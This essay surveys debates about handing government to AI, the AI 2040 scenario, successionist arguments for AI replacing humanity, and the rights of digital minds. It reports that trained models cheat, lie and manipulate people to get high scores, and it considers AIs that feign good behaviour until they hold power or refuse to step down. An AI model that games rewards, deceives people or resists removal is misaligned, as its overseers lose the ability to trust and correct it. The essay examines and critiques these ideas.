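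The AI Futures Project makes a similar case against Plan S, its name for an indefinite halt to developing more capable AI. It considers Plan S a serious alternative that might be better than Plan A, but expects it to break down within about a decade and lead to another race. Nate Soares prefers a halt because he thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard but international agreements can last should therefore prefer a halt or Aguirre's limits. Plan A makes more sense to someone who thinks ten years of alignment research would probably be enough and that no agreement would last much longer.

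### Whether Plan A ends in AI rule anyway

Richard Ngo, whom the group paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, would prefer a much slower handover. Zvi says that he and the authors would too. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they start giving it power over them in 2040. In an online discussion of the philosophical problems that would remain, one of the AI Futures Project's authors wrote that "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point".

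The 2040 date is meant only as an illustration. If researchers had not solved alignment by then, the pause could continue for as long as they needed. Even after the handover, Alexander would wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs advised it.

But the paper also argues that the agreement probably can't hold for many decades. If so, governments in 2040 could not wait indefinitely, and might have to choose between trusting AIs they still had doubts about and letting the race begin again. Voters who thought their government had chosen badly could replace it at the next election, but the new government could not take back control of the missiles.

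## Handing government to AI

Plan A ends in a handover, a deliberate transfer of governing authority from people to AI. In the autumn of 2026 there was a heated public argument, mostly among people who build AI or write about it, about whether anyone should want a handover.

### From a self-driving car to the final say over law

In a handover, people give AI power on purpose, whereas in a takeover AI seizes it against their wishes. A handover also involves a decision that somebody could have opposed at the time, unlike a gradual loss of influence that nobody decides on. It goes further than delegating a task, because people who delegate can overrule the AI or take the task back.

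Handing decisions to AI is delegation as long as people can take them back. A passenger in a self-driving car delegates only the driving, since she still picks the destination and her city can ban the cars. A tax office that lets AI choose whom to audit delegates something more serious, because the choices affect people who never agreed to the arrangement. Even so, taxpayers can appeal and ministers can switch the system off. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and put it in charge of public tenders. This was also delegation, because Rama could remove Diella at any time.

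An AI that set interest rates as independently as a central bank would be closer to a handover. Ministers could not reverse its decisions, but parliament could still repeal the law that gave it the job. Parliament would lose that power if an AI had the final say over what the law meant, because the AI could rule that a vote to dismiss it was invalid. People would then have handed over government even if they still held elections and wrote most of the laws, much as they do in *AI 2040* after giving AI the final say over nuclear weapons.

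### Alexander's five arrangements

Scott Alexander defended the idea of handing government to AI in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). He complains that critics confuse it with successionism, which he describes as AI killing people or overriding their interests. He thinks that would be very bad. Supporters of a handover want people to put their own interests first but think aligned AI in control might serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

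He regards the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, cities would eventually use them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He suspects that people who dislike the idea rely on a nationalist view of the state, in which citizens feel good because one of their own is in charge.

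The comparison with rubbish collection is weaker than it looks. A city can replace a contractor it dislikes, but a government commands the police and can refuse to leave. Governments also decide which services people should get and who should pay for them, so they are the customer as well as the provider.

In the weakest of the five arrangements Alexander describes, "Kemalist AI", elected politicians would go on governing. He argues that democracy survives partly because a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, many of whom believe in it. Robot soldiers would have to take orders from someone. If that were the president, the president could stage a coup at any time. If the orders also needed approval from the Speaker of the House and the heads of the armed forces, they could all conspire to rule together. A country could require 51% of voters to approve every military order with personal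 digital keys, but Alexander doubts that any country would. He would therefore build military AIs that believe in democracy themselves.

The name presumably refers to Turkey, whose army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. Its officers forced out elected governments in 1960, 1971 and 1980 and later returned power to civilians, but after the 1960 coup they hanged the prime minister. An AI guardian of democracy would also have to judge when democracy was in danger, and nobody could correct it if it judged badly.

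The scenario in Alexander's "President Claude" would require a constitutional amendment allowing an AI to run for president. He imagines a 2028 election between four well-known American politicians and Claude 10, a future model that can't lie, wants nothing for itself, asks for advice where it is weak, and agrees with the voter more than its rivals do. He asks whether the voter would really choose a worse candidate because that candidate is human. He argues that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them.

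The example is persuasive mainly because the voter already knows all these things about Claude 10. It also describes a fairly mild handover. If the 2032 election still took place and the AI would leave office after losing it, voters would keep the final say.

The "Parliament of Angels" would give every citizen an AI delegate, much like those Aviv Ovadya proposed at Duvenaud's workshop. A voter might train hers by writing essays, or by naming a favourite political commentator and listing the few points on which she disagrees with them. It would then vote as she would if she were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's delegates. Alexander thinks this could avoid both corrupt representatives and badly informed referendums. He illustrates the second problem with an invented Californian "End Homelessness Act" that spends one cent on homelessness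 and $10 billion on the group that proposed it.

Letting AI delegates vote for people may leave them more control than "President Claude" would, because any voter could overrule her delegate. Alexander nevertheless ranks it as the stronger form of handover. The power to overrule would mean little if hardly anyone used it. A delegate that votes like an improved version of its owner will sometimes vote for things she opposes, and she will have to work out whether it is wiser than she is or has gone wrong.

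Michael Parekh (2026) calls the fourth arrangement "Night Watchman" in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* Political philosophers use this phrase for a minimal state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. An AI in that role might interfere less than an AI president would. But to keep the peace it would have to be stronger than any army, so people probably couldn't remove it.

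Alexander calls the last arrangement "God". Once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) thinks Alexander favours this arrangement, though she says she may have misread him.

### The case for a handover

The case for handing government to AI combines four claims: superintelligence will exist, people won't be able to supervise it, human rulers who commanded it would be dangerous, and an aligned AI would govern better than those rulers would.

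Paul Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI will be much better than people at almost everything within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano wants companies to slow down, so he doesn't treat superintelligence as inevitable. An unnamed builder of AI at a large company told Teslo that nobody could stop it now. He didn't want AI to rule humanity, but he could see no other future.

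Christiano expects that people would have very little chance of controlling such systems. Elon Musk, quoted in Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism*, finds it hard to imagine people in charge of an intelligence far greater than all of theirs combined. However, people often control others who know more than they do, as when presidents dismiss generals or shareholders dismiss chief executives. They rely on rival experts to tell them when something is wrong, and on courts and police to enforce their decisions. To control superintelligence this way, people would need AI advisers they trusted and a means of enforcement that the AI couldn't defeat.

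Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies long-term futures, shares Alexander's fear of human rulers. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball calls concentration of power the most serious long-term risk from AI, because automation could let rulers do without people's cooperation. Alexander adds that the danger never goes away, because a dictator with sufficiently advanced technology has to win only once. If a permanent coup had a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be about 37%.

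This is a good argument for keeping any small group from commanding an automated army. It supports "Kemalist AI" much more strongly than "God", since a country can guard against coups without letting AI write its school curriculum. It also applies to the people who would train the guardian, because a president who could secretly change what the military AIs understood by "democracy" could gain much the same power without a coup.

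Alexander's case for an AI ruler starts from his view that human politicians are very bad. He mourns the lives that better ones would have saved, and expects that another fifty years of decline at the recent pace would end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. Even readers who share his pessimism may doubt that people could recognise a better ruler. If people are unable to supervise a superintelligence, they may also be unable to establish that it is aligned.

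A supporter could answer that checking an AI once, slowly and before it has any power, is easier than supervising millions of its decisions a day. People could also check a modest AI and let it check a slightly stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. But errors would accumulate. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on the right values, those values would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten generations. At 95% per generation, the chance would be about 60%.

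Even if all four claims are true, a handover might only be the best way to live with a superintelligence that people should never have built. Zvi, who dislikes handovers, roughly agrees. He argues that, apart from not building superintelligence at all, every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. But a halt might not last either, as the AI Futures Project warns, and the argument over handovers would then resume.

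### Whether anyone could confirm alignment

Christiano set out the evidence against trusting today's methods in three public lectures in November. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that companies train AI to get high scores, and that the resulting models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. An AI being considered for a role in government would be especially hard to assess, because if it wanted power, it would have a strong reason to behave well until it had some.

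Jack Despain Zhou, an American essayist, argues that better methods wouldn't be enough. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) describes every person, group and AI as a coalition of conflicting wills. Humanity therefore has no single will for an AI to carry out, and wouldn't have one even on reflection. Zhou adds that any permanent settlement between these wills would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

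He is probably right that perfect alignment is impossible, but a handover might not require it. Human governments also have conflicting aims and create losers, and an AI would only have to do better than they do. His stronger point is that people who lose an election can accept the result because they may win the next one, and an AI that settled a dispute forever would take away that reason.

### Consent

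Teslo can't see what part the consent of most of humanity would play in a handover, or what democracy would mean after one. Zhou, whose daughter was about to be born when he wrote his essay, says he does not consent.

"President Claude" includes a form of consent. Amending the American constitution usually requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and the AI would still have to win the election. That is more consent than most governments in history have had, and it would be enough for an AI that governed only the United States and could lose office. But Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so their votes could not authorise an AI to arrange the whole world.

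Future generations are a harder problem because nobody can ask for their consent. Every constitution binds people born too late to vote on it, but they can usually amend it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later freedom. A majority that voted for an irrevocable handover would give up its own later freedom, along with that of its children and everyone who had voted against.

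### The value of governing ourselves

Mill also argued in 1861 that people would become passive under a despot who ruled well and managed all their affairs for them, because people develop judgement by using it. An AI government could try to prevent this by leaving many decisions to people, but they might take those decisions less seriously if they knew it would step in before anything went badly wrong.

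Self-government may matter even if it doesn't improve people's characters. The philosopher David Estlund argued in 2008 that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to order him to eat it. Amodei similarly says he would never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he points out that advocates of autocracy have praised its efficiency since ancient Greece.

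Ball calls his version "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, he told an audience at Harvard in October that people's history of building civilisation justifies their continued control of it, even if AI joins the conversation. The magazine objects that he never explains why human activity is worth protecting, apart from its being human. It prefers an argument based on virtue, in which AI helps people to become better and freer. That would give people something to aim for, but if virtue entitles someone to govern, an AI with more virtue than people would have a better claim than they do.

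Some evidence suggests that people value having a say in government for its own sake. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer found that Swiss residents were happier in cantons where citizens could vote directly on more issues. Foreign residents, who lived under the same policies but couldn't vote, benefited less. Later researchers found no robust link between direct democracy and happiness after allowing for differences such as language and religion, so the finding is weak support at best.

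Hardly anyone treats self-government as an absolute value. Democracies let unelected judges overrule popular laws and central bankers set interest rates because they expect better results. Anyone who accepts these arrangements but would never accept an AI legislature has to explain the difference. The best explanation is probably that people can still replace the judges and bankers and change the laws that give them power.

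### Taking power back

The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies and limited them to six months in office. The practice worked for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. An AI might similarly begin as a temporary guardian, for example to keep order during a few dangerous years. The outcome would then depend on whether it stepped down when people asked.

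An AI that would always step down when asked would leave people with the final say, so they would not have fully handed over government. They would still face the danger that worries Alexander, because a human tyrant could ask it to step down. An AI that refused would protect them from the tyrant but might be impossible to remove if its values were wrong. Rules about who may dismiss it, and after how long, could reduce both dangers. No rule would remove both, because somebody has to decide whether a request to step down is legitimate.

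Opposition to an AI government might also be hard to organise. Zhou reports that Claude Fable 5.2 often recognises him from his unpublished essays, and even from conversations with it as short as ten or twelve messages. James Madison and his co-authors published *The Federalist Papers* under a false name, but opponents of an AI ruler that recognised everyone's prose could not count on a false name to hide their identity.

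Irreversibility is a reason to wait, but waiting has risks too. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, and each year of human rule carries a 1% chance of permanent dictatorship. Waiting another year improves the odds of avoiding both dictatorship and a misaligned AI if research that year would raise the chance of alignment above about 91%. This calculation leaves out the benefits people would miss by waiting. It also assumes that a dictator and a misaligned AI would be equally bad, and someone who expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone would not accept that.

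### Who supports a handover

Few prominent people have openly called for handing government to AI, so much of the dispute is about what others privately believe. In *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from his Harvard lecture, Ball says that many people in the industry expect human primacy to end, but usually whisper it or leave it unsaid. His example, in which competition pushes companies to let AI run things, is closer to gradual drift than to a deliberate handover. Ball speaks for himself, not for OpenAI, and a consensus that people rarely state is difficult to check. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed it.

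According to a hostile account in The Harvard Salient, Ball's remedies include restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. He would rely on agreements and incentives because he fears that strict regulation would drive development underground. The magazine objects that his approach would create a monopoly. Ball himself worries about concentrated power, so he would need to explain who could remove the trusted few.

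Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control. He would use aligned AIs to monitor other AIs, and keep the aligned ones far enough ahead that no misaligned AI became strong enough to endanger the world. He doesn't think the world is on course to achieve this. It would require a limit on the rate of progress, and he has no good way to set or enforce one.

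Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the pro-handover view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She based this impression on conversations, not a survey, and had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published it. Her figure also covers a range of attitudes. Parekh says some of the people Teslo describes welcome rule by a benevolent AI, while others are resigned to it as a way to avoid something worse. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the estimate as the share who "support" a handover, which is a stronger claim.

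The argument reached a wider audience on 25 November, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. They run competitors of Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading only days earlier, so they had commercial as well as principled reasons to distinguish themselves from it.

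Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He thinks that letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug is often desirable, but that letting it run the world is different. He also said Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

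Williams is unconvinced, partly because he thinks other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Parekh reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke in a 2025 interview of an expected "handoff". Zhou cites a 2023 company slide describing a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Amodei himself once said that the closest picture of a good future was in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where benevolent AIs run a civilisation of contented people.

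None of this shows that Amodei is lying. Someone can admire a fictional society without planning to create it. Zvi doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval, and says the denial matches all of Amodei's other public statements that he knows of. The evidence suggests that people at Anthropic disagree. Amodei also wants democratic control of AI far more capable than any voter or official, but has not explained in detail how it would work.

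### What the public thinks

In an interview that spread widely in November, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team said that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and that people should be angry with him. He wasn't worried about their anger because he lived in a bubble and would never meet them. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, contrasts this with a Blue Rose Research poll that asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that Silicon Valley considers utopian. She reports that Americans do not see them as desirable. Answers to such questions depend heavily on how the pollster describes the future, since "AI runs the government" and "AI ends poverty and war" could describe the same future.

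Most polls measure opinion on the pace of AI rather than on whether it should govern. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, which may explain some of the spread. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans. These results reveal little about support for AI rule, because a person could want slower progress to give researchers time to build an AI fit to govern.

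The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. A combined total of about 64% thought either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it.

A 2021 survey by researchers at IE University in Spain came closer to asking about AI rule. The researchers asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Across Europe 51% were in favour, with 66% in favour in Spain and 69% against in Britain. In China 75% were in favour, and in the United States 60% were against. With about 250 people surveyed per country, each national figure could easily be wrong by six percentage points.

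The respondents answered before ChatGPT existed, and many may have wanted to punish their politicians more than they wanted an AI in parliament. They were also considering giving AI a few seats in a legislature that people could still vote out, rather than handing power to an AI that nobody can remove. Still, Williams's claim that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public rests on American polling, and Spaniards or Chinese people might answer differently.

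## The case for AI successors

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, whereas supporters of a handover want AI to govern for people's benefit. The successionist view seems rare. Teslo doesn't think it is common even in San Francisco, though she has overheard people there say that everyone could disappear as long as something better took our place. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, held a symposium in New York about building an AI worthy of replacing us. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that he told Brad Carson, a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool, that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with Carson.

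### Predicting replacement and welcoming it

Expecting AI to replace people is different from wanting it to. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would replace us if anyone built it, and is horrified by the prospect, while Land expected something similar and welcomed it.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was fairly cheerful about machines succeeding humanity. He expected machines to become as complex as people within a century, and described a future in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He called this world "postbiological" and denied that it meant oblivion. He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also imagined a robot surgeon that moved a patient's mind into a computer one layer of brain at a time, so some of our successors might once have been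 people.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how AI can learn from rewards, treats whether succession will happen separately from whether to welcome it. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, he argues in four steps that succession is inevitable: humanity has no single authority or agreed view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton also counts "augmented humans" as possible successors, so his forecast could come true even if the successors were people with computer implants in their brains.

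The last step fits our own species' dominance over other apes, but the cleverest people rarely hold the most power. The first step describes a situation that Sutton also recommends. In his talk *The future of AI*, he opposed fear-based centralised control of AI and called for decentralised cooperation. If people took his advice, they would give up one of the few means of preventing succession, so succession would be partly their choice.

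Sutton has different reasons for welcoming AI successors. He argues that people and animals reproduce without understanding how their own minds work, whereas AI starts an age in which intelligent beings design each other. He ranks this change with the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life, and thinks "we should be proud" of it. But an event can be important without being good. Today's AI also doesn't fit his description very well, because engineers train models without fully understanding how they work.

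According to Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is cleverer, more capable and better able to survive than humanity as a whole, and therefore matters more morally. He predicts people will "fade out" not long after AGI arrives. He doubts we will have much control over this, but hopes we can arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Much of his case is therefore advice for people who accept his prediction, and someone who thinks humanity can survive AGI has less reason to look for a successor.

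In Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis asks whether creating superintelligence could be the purpose of human life, even if nothing else of ours remained in 10,000 years. She answers that "man evolved to mine the silicon", though she declines to predict what AI will do. She compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main software and then stops. The comparison comes from Elon Musk, who wrote in 2014 that he hoped people were not merely a bootloader for superintelligence, and in 2025 that they increasingly appeared to be one. Teslo reports that Musk now describes superintelligence spreading to the stars as "a great success condition" for a bootloader.

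Davis acknowledges that having a function does not guarantee a purpose one could accept. She cites Nozick's example of people who discover that aliens bred them for food, which explains why they exist but gives them no such purpose. Her argument therefore requires the successors to be good, and she calls this its "most tenuous" part. She reasons that if anything truly matters, silicon minds should be able to discover it as well as we can, and that if nothing does, we lose nothing by trying.

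This leaves out the likely possibility that pain matters because it is terrible for whoever feels it, and that a superintelligence could know this without caring. A con man can understand his victim's distress in the same way. Davis says Yudkowsky is pessimistic because he decided that nothing has real meaning, but Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts about what would make a future worth living in. He fears that AI would not care about such things.

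### Whether preferring people is a prejudice

The main argument for AI successors resembles Singer's case for animals. Its proponents hold that what matters is experience, knowledge or some other kind of flourishing, whatever species has it, and that AI could have far more of it than people. They conclude that preferring people just because they are human is a prejudice, like preferring people of one's own race. Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side.

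Even if all this is true, it doesn't follow that AI should replace anyone. Singer did not argue that pigs should replace farmers if pigs turned out to be happier. The case for replacement must also assume that only the total amount of good matters, so that enough good in new lives makes up for the loss of existing ones. A reader discussing *Alignment and succession*, a post about successionism, imagines a designed forest with plenty of moose and bees, no ticks or mosquitoes, and bears that never attack people. The reader would happily see it replace many poorer forests, but not all of them, because variety is also valuable.

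People may also have good reasons to value particular lives. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we should sometimes keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something slightly better, as a college might preserve its old chapel. *Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar argument about our descendants. Suppose chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. That would be very different from chimpanzees evolving into people. The writer would rather see our own descendants settle other planets slowly than have AI do it faster, even if that produced less good overall.

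Such loyalty isn't necessarily a prejudice. A father who rescues his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's child doesn't have to believe the stranger's child is worth less. But it would be wrong for him to harm other children to give his daughter a small advantage. Loyalty to humanity can likewise justify refusing to let AI replace us without justifying cruelty to digital minds.

Hanson replies in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of evolution, a descendant is anything that resembles an earlier thing because that thing helped cause it. AIs inherit our culture, which has shaped human evolution more than DNA has for hundreds of thousands of years. He adds that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. One reader objects that changing the meaning of the word doesn't give anyone a reason to care.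 Adoptive parents come to love children who share none of their DNA by raising them, and adoption doesn't require the rest of the family to disappear.

Even if AI successors were humanity's kin, people could still have reason to fear giving them power. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor and that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. But their lack of influence could equally be a reason to give them more.

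The people AI replaced would also have to agree. Sutton himself wants change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which rules out much of what successionists are willing to consider. Vox reports that successionists think AIs could become our moral superiors, but a morally superior being would presumably not push aside people who wanted to stay. An AI willing to do so would give us reason to doubt that it was a worthy successor.

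### Whether the successors would feel anything

If experience is what matters, the case for AI successors depends on whether AI has any. Faggella's definition doesn't mention consciousness, but the British astronomer Martin Rees makes it a condition in an episode of Faggella's interview series. The episode's title gives his view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 when digital minds might arrive. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those whose lives could go well or badly to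 at least roughly the same degree as a typical person's.

The median participant thought digital minds were 90% likely to be possible in principle. The median probability that somebody would have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be machine learning systems, like today's AI.

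These figures deserve little weight. Caviola and Saad recruited mostly through research groups and organisations interested in the subject, so their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. In a larger survey, the median date was also 2050 among both AI researchers and the American public. That suggests the date isn't merely a product of the smaller sample, but may also mean experts know hardly more than anyone else. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so even in 2050 nobody may be able to tell whether the forecasts were right.

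Most participants also thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. If they are right, the first AIs able to take our place might have no experiences.

### Three galaxies without people

Suppose that digital minds fill the galaxy. They have friends, make music and enjoy their lives, but no humans are left. If an asteroid had already killed all humans, almost anyone would prefer this galaxy to an empty one. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that a worthy successor would be worth building if human extinction were almost inevitable.

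A civilization of digital minds is much harder to justify if people have to make way for it. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and leaving the solar system to humanity would deny the digital minds only one of them. Someone who cared only about total happiness would therefore lose almost nothing by keeping humanity, and anyone who also cared about people would gain a great deal.

The digital minds might be so strange that we could not recognise their happiness. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the American neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes a "Shakespeare test", which asks whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare. He reasons that if it couldn't, love, families and rivalry would have changed beyond recognition. Failing the test would be a reason to mourn what had gone, but it wouldn't make the minds' happiness worthless, just as a dolphin's happiness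 isn't worthless because it can't understand Shakespeare.

Now suppose the machines are just as capable but feel nothing. They prove theorems and build cities around distant stars, and nobody enjoys any of it. If only experience matters, this galaxy is no better than an empty one. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake might disagree. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. Most people find that hard to believe, and a theorem that no one understands seems an even weaker substitute for human life.

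This galaxy might look exactly like the happy one from the outside. Asking the machines wouldn't help much, because AI trained on human writing can describe joy whether or not it feels any. Competition might also remove consciousness from minds that began with it. Someone who thought the happy galaxy would be good enough might still gamble on it, but they wouldn't need to hurry. If the galaxy stays habitable for ten billion years, spending a thousand years studying consciousness would use only a ten-millionth of that time.

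In the last case, humans die out gradually because they choose to have few children. If the whole world had South Korea's birth rate, about 0.75 children per woman in 2024, each generation would be a little over a third the size of the one before. The population would fall from eight billion to fewer than a million in nine generations, or roughly 270 years. AIs could look after the last people and then carry on alone. This future avoids the objection about consent, at least if people are free to choose how many children to have.

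People who have few or no children might not be choosing freely. Parents who can't afford a home, or young people whose AI companions are designed to keep them from looking for anyone else, are responding to pressures that somebody could remove. Voluntary extinction would also require almost everyone to choose to have few or no children for centuries, because any group that kept having large families would eventually grow.

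Even a voluntary and peaceful end to humanity could spoil the lives of people who saw it coming. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that much of what we do would seem pointless if we knew that humanity would die out soon after our own deaths, even if nobody died early. A scientist might see little reason to start work on a cure that would take sixty years to develop. A successionist could answer that AI would continue many of our projects. That might comfort a mathematician, but probably not someone trying to keep a small language alive for her grandchildren.

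### Why digital minds could live well on so little

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom ask what we would owe to digital minds that could get far more well-being out of resources than we can. Such minds could be cheap to copy and run, and could enjoy virtual luxuries that cost almost nothing. Their designers might keep their pleasures from fading with familiarity, as human pleasures tend to, and could perhaps give them joys more intense than any brain can produce. Digital minds could also run faster than ours and so experience more each year, though this would take more power.

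An average American uses energy at a rate of about 9,000 watts, including transport and industry. If a digital mind needed 100 watts, about as much as a human body, the same energy would support 90 of them. If each also had three times as much welfare per hour as a person, on average, the energy would produce 270 times as much welfare as it does now. These figures are only illustrative, but fairly modest assumptions can produce a very large ratio.

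Nozick used a similar idea against utilitarianism in 1974. He imagined a "utility monster" that gained so much from everything it consumed that maximising total happiness would mean sacrificing everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that technology could make such beings real, either as single minds with enormous capacities or as vast numbers of ordinary ones. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted that minds with over a thousand times a person's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years of the first digital mind. But the median forecast was that, if the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, digital minds together would match the capacity for welfare of a billion people within five years of its creation.

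The comparison assumes that we can add up welfare across minds. If a million copies of a mind have exactly the same happy afternoon, it isn't obvious whether that is a million times as good as one copy having it, or no better. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone must create these minds. Not creating a happy mind doesn't harm that mind, but one that already exists can suffer if we neglect it. Governments would therefore do better to decide which minds people may create before anyone creates them.

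### Votes for minds that can be copied

Equal votes are a good way to share power partly because nobody can produce voters quickly. A digital mind that doubled its copies every day would have more than 50 million within 26 days, if it could find enough computers to run them. If each copy cost a dollar to run on polling day, 50 million votes would cost $50 million, less than a hundredth of what candidates and their supporters spent on American federal elections in 2024. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society can't safely combine unlimited copying with one vote for every mind.

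A government could divide a mind's vote among its copies, so that a thousand copies had a thousandth of a vote each. This would be reasonable on the day they split. Thirty years later, the copies might have different jobs, friends and politics, and would be unequal citizens only because of how they began. A waiting period before new minds could vote would stop someone from creating them just for one election, but not a group that planned decades ahead. Limiting the number of copies would protect equal votes but restrict a freedom to reproduce that most countries give people.

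Important laws could also require a majority of each kind of mind. Belgium similarly requires majorities among both Dutch-speaking and French-speaking members of parliament for some constitutional matters. Under such a rule, people could block a law that took away their land, and digital minds could block one that allowed owners to delete them. But if there were a million digital minds for every person, the human veto might come to look like the privilege of a tiny aristocracy.

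### How both could do well

The conflict over resources may be easier to settle than the one over votes. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to people, giving everything to digital minds that benefit more from resources, and giving those minds 99.99% while people keep 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, the third option is almost as good as the second, and it could still make people extremely rich. For example, 0.01% of the sun's output is about two billion times the world's current energy use. Shared among eight billion people, it would give each person about a quarter of what the whole world uses today.

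The arrangement would last only if the digital minds could not take the remaining 0.01%, and if their numbers did not grow until they were desperate for it. It would therefore need limits on copying and an enforcer that both sides trusted. Sutton offers a looser version in a talk reported in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He argues that AI and people can both flourish through decentralised cooperation, without a common purpose. That may work between parties who need each other, but it offers less protection to people who have nothing to offer AI.

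Developers could try to avoid conflict by building minds that are happy to serve us. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. A mind that enjoyed its work would not be a slave in the usual sense, but its makers would have chosen its desires for their own convenience. Developers might do better to give digital minds interests of their own that rarely compete with ours, such as an interest in mathematics rather than in farmland.

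People could also become digital minds themselves. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humanity could either bring AI into being and then fade away or work out how to merge with it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* raises the questions of who would be allowed to merge and who would own the computers. A person emulated on a company's servers would depend on that company to exist, so even people who had merged with AI would need enforceable rights.

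Protecting digital minds could make it harder to keep people safe from them. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants pointed out that monitoring an AI or shutting it down might harm it, while rules against either would weaken human control. Others thought the two aims could support each other, since an AI that shared our goals would need less coercion. A government could partly reconcile them by saving a copy of any AI it shut down as a suspected threat, so that it could restart the AI if the suspicion proved false.
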